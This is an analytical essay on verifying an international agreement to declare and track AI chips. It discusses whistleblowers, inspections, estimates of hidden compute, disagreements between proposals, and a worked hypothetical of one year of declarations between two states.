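Whistleblowers could reveal things that sensors cannot detect. Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 to Llama 3 and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini, and these lists probably leave out most of the people who build and run the data centres. The MIRI draft would offer whistleblowers asylum and cancel any contract that forbids them to speak. Baker and colleagues think such programmes could start quickly, but say it is unclear how well they would work because a state can choose a small, loyal staff. As AI takes over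 more of the engineering, fewer people will know what a project is doing.

Any of these leads may end in a request to inspect a suspected site. Under the MIRI draft, the host has 24 hours to let inspectors in, and officials may search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime. Each country has to accept up to 20 such inspections a year, but the agreement's Executive Council has to approve each one by consensus. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the council's members are the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of itself. Inspections are much harder to block under the Chemical Weapons Convention, yet nobody demanded one in Syria.

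Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that governments tend not to demand challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful ally. They propose that unusual monitoring data should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government would have to make an accusation. The parties would need to know the false-alarm rate before they agreed to automatic inspections.

### How much could stay hidden?

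Scher and colleagues rate how much each method would help one country check another, for clusters of different sizes measured in H100-equivalents. "High" means they rate a method "very useful", and "some" means a method is useful but nobody can rely on it.

| Method | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain records | High | High | High | High | High |
| Inspections | High | High | High | High | Some |
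| Satellites and aircraft | High | High | Some | – | – |
| Electricity data | High | High | – | – | – |
| Interviews and human sources | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| Whistleblowers | High | High | High | High | High |

These estimates are based on judgment rather than measurement, and some look optimistic. For example, one or two people can run a cluster of 16 chips, so there may be no potential whistleblower.

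Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figures to estimate how many chips could be in unknown places. Of 20.2 million chips worldwide (probably H100-equivalents, which is how Epoch AI counts), Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to an owner. It had matched 15 per cent to a particular data centre, though it was looking only for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would identify the owners of most of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit isn't strict, because a known owner can still keep chips in an unknown place. They conclude that a state that tried to hide chips might conceal a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult.

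The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated with 80 per cent confidence that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power before an agreement with the United States. A reader quotes this estimate in the comments on the group's *Additional research for Plan A* (2026). It assumes that China begins a year before the agreement, that both governments are competent, and that the United States gets no unambiguous evidence of the diversion. With a world total of 40 million H100-equivalents, the range would be 40,000 to 560,000. The group's own median is higher, at 1.5 million, because its scenario takes place when the world has far more chips, and it doesn't allow for later detection. The group says its members had different intuitions about hidden projects and remain very uncertain.

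One estimate measures the size of a single site, and the other measures a country's whole hidden stock. Both imply that verification could rule out a hidden project on the scale of the leading companies much more easily than one of 40,000 chips. Yet 40,000 chips would be enough to exceed the MIRI draft's training limit within hours.

### Where the proposals disagree

The main proposals all recommend that governments track new chips from the factory, because few companies make them and many buildings could hold them. The proposals differ on what else inspectors can rely on.

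Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which should be able to catch a violation on its own. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues treat satellites, suppliers' documents and inspections of suspected sites only as supplements, because a determined state could get round them. Scher and Thiergart rely more on inspectors and argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology.

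Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals, including these two, by the problem each measure would solve. They found that the proposals focus more on monitoring known data centres than on tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as smaller amounts of compute come to matter. They are confident about known data centres because inspectors can cut the power as a last resort.

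Baker and colleagues are less confident, at least about security features in chips. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's products that provide this kind of security. If existing AI chips proved not secure enough, replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Cutting power to the chips would avoid the problem, but a state is unlikely to agree to that for chips its companies and hospitals use every day.

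Estimates of how long the technology will take also vary. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, estimates that verifying rules on how data centres develop and run AI could be possible within a few years, given serious effort. This would require purpose-built monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides had checked. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years just to develop meters that count a chip's operations, and another four years to get them into enough chips. These delays affect rules on what chips do, but counting chips needs none of this equipment, so a declaration could come years before a fully verifiable limit on training.

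In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools the IAEA uses. Krawec rated a hardware inventory, the closest match to a declaration of chips, as having low feasibility because no international body exists that could demand one. Voluntary reports by AI companies got a medium rating, and a public database of news, patents, shipping data and research papers got a high one. Scher and Thiergart assume governments that are already determined to cooperate, so their rating and Krawec's don't necessarily conflict.

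Krawec's ranking also shows that the easiest tools provide the least assurance. A database can be ready soon because it needs nobody's permission, but it will mostly contain what companies chose to publish. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) likewise warns that self-reporting cannot replace outside oversight.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, concluded that with some preparation the foreseeable verification problems would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed before. That seems right for counting declared chips but more doubtful for finding hidden ones, given how much nuclear inspectors missed in Iraq before 1991.

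### Can better checking make agreement harder?

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. They failed to agree on a full ban, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, the only kind that needed such inspections. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) uses this history to argue that solving one verification problem for AI can make another worse.

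In this argument, fear of spying and doubt about compliance reinforce each other. A state that fears inspectors will learn its secrets limits what they can see, which leaves the other side less sure that it is complying. Politicians there who dislike the agreement use the doubt to demand stronger proof, which requires more intrusive inspections and makes the first state more afraid of spying. Better technology doesn't necessarily help. An AI system that can detect a forbidden training run in power data can also infer from the same data when a laboratory runs its experiments and how often its equipment fails. A state also has to consider what future systems might learn from data it hands over now.

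Daley suggests designing each check to show whether a state is complying and reveal as little else as possible, and letting the inspected state see exactly what inspectors collected. For example, a monthly total would show that a site used 50 per cent more electricity than its declared chips could, while a reading every minute would also expose the timing of each experiment. Daley also suggests that experts from both sides test the methods together before governments commit to positions. Scientists did this for the later nuclear test ban, but it took two decades. Daley expects such measures to slow the loop but not end it.

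The loop should be weaker for a declaration of chips than for the monitoring of training runs, Daley's main example. Baker and colleagues consider information about who owns which chips much less sensitive than the models and code that run on them. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. A register of chips still has military value, since it shows how much computing power a state could mobilise and where. But governments could begin with counts and locations and leave the more intrusive checks until they had seen something of how each other behaved.

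Another objection is that owners spread their chips around the world before anyone thought of declaring them. Scher and colleagues reply that most of the computing power is in relatively few large data centres, which authorities could secure first. Koopmanschap and Barten add that the search for existing chips only has to succeed once if governments track all new ones. Both replies hold for most chips but not for the last few per cent, and that remainder grows the longer governments wait. If the first search missed 1 per cent of the world's chips, it would have missed about 200,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and would miss over 400,000 a year later.

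Developers can also spread training over many small sites. MIRI found that its first definition of a cluster did not deal with this well enough, so it added the limit on memory. In its simulations, the change nearly doubled the cost of such a project and forced it to use five times as many sites. If each site had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being discovered in a given year, the chance that at least one would be discovered is about 33 per cent with 4,000 sites and about 86 per cent with 20,000. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that such a network would stay secret. However, its simulations extrapolate from much smaller experiments, and inspectors who found one site would still have to connect it to the others.

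Finally, the hardware may change too fast for inspectors to keep up. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the inspection procedures for chemical weapons have hardly changed since 1997, while AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior AI engineer may earn $500,000 to $3 million, but this gap is less of a problem for counting chips, which doesn't require a leading researcher. Changes in chip design matter more, because new chips do more work with the same power. If efficiency doubles, a site just below the 10-megawatt limit for satellite detection could hold 20,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. Sampling from shipping records doesn't have this weakness, because a chip's speed doesn't affect how easily its serial number can be traced.

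### An imagined first year

Suppose two states, A and B, agree to declare their AI chips. For every site with more than 1,000 H100-equivalents, they will list the location and the chips' models and serial numbers. They will give one estimated total for all smaller sites. The declarations cover chips held on 1 January, and from that day neither state may move chips between large sites without notice. The states also agree in advance to accept a declaration if fewer than 1,000 chips remain unexplained and documents or physical evidence support every explanation. The previous autumn, their experts rehearsed an inspection at one data centre in each country.

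In March, B declares 550,000 chips at 80 large sites and an estimated 50,000 more at small sites. Foreign manufacturers report shipping 640,000 chips to B, which has papers for 15,000 that it re-exported and 10,000 that it scrapped. B should therefore have 615,000 chips, 15,000 more than it declared. The estimate for small sites could easily be wrong by that much, so the gap alone doesn't prove anything.

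**The correction period runs for 90 days, from March to June.** During this time, either state can correct its declaration without penalty. B finds eight university computing centres that thought the agreement applied only to companies, and adds their 9,000 chips. It also removes 2,000 chips that were counted twice because both a landlord and a tenant had listed them. B's total is now 607,000, and the gap has shrunk to 8,000. One of A's companies filled in the form in H100-equivalents and reported 26,000 B200s as 65,000 chips, so A lowers its total by 39,000.

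From May to August, A's inspectors carry out baseline inspections at all of B's largest sites and a random selection of the others. They check samples of serial numbers, compare each site's monthly electricity use with its declared chips, and put cameras on the loading bays. They find only one discrepancy, at a site where the operator's list still had the old serial numbers of 40 faulty chips that a supplier had replaced. B corrects the list.

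A's satellites also pick up a building that B didn't declare, and the utility confirms that it draws a steady 14 megawatts. A asks to inspect it, and B agrees. The inspectors find a cryptocurrency mine with no AI chips.

In September, inspectors pick 300 serial numbers at random from the manufacturers' shipping records. B shows them 285 of the chips and produces export or scrapping papers for 12, but it can't find the other three. That is 1 per cent of the sample, which suggests that about 6,400 chips are missing in all, but the sample is so small that the number could be anywhere from about 1,300 to 18,500.

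All three chips went to the same importer, which had bought 7,000. A sends B a formal question. Ten days later B answers that the importer went bankrupt and that most of its chips are in a customs warehouse while its creditors argue over them. B had sent its declaration forms only to companies that run data centres, so the customs service never received one.

In October, inspectors test B's explanation. They count 6,700 chips in crates at the warehouse, and the serial numbers match the importer's invoices. The customs seals are intact and date from the previous November. The warehouse has never drawn more than 50 kilowatts, while 6,700 working H100s would need nearly 7 megawatts. The importer had sold the other 300 chips to small companies, and inspectors trace 210 of those chips.

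In A's parliament, opponents of the agreement say that if B lost track of one warehouse, there may be others, and they demand all of B's import records. B refuses because the records would reveal military purchases. This starts Daley's loop, but the inspectors find a narrower test. They pick another 1,900 serial numbers from the shipping records, leaving out the importer's chips. If more than 1,000 other chips were missing, a sample of that size would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time. B accounts for every chip in the sample without opening its import records.

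In November, B amends its declaration to include the warehouse. Because the correction period is over and the inspectors asked about the warehouse before B declared it, B has to accept the agreement's penalty of three extra inspections the following year. It also starts sending its forms to customs warehouses and bankruptcy courts.

In December, A accepts B's declaration with 90 chips still untraced, and lists those chips in its published finding. The finding covers only chips that foreign manufacturers shipped to B. B also has a small chip factory, which both states had left out of the first year's count. A's inspectors have been counting the factory's finished chips since 1 January, but they have only the factory's own records for chips made before then.
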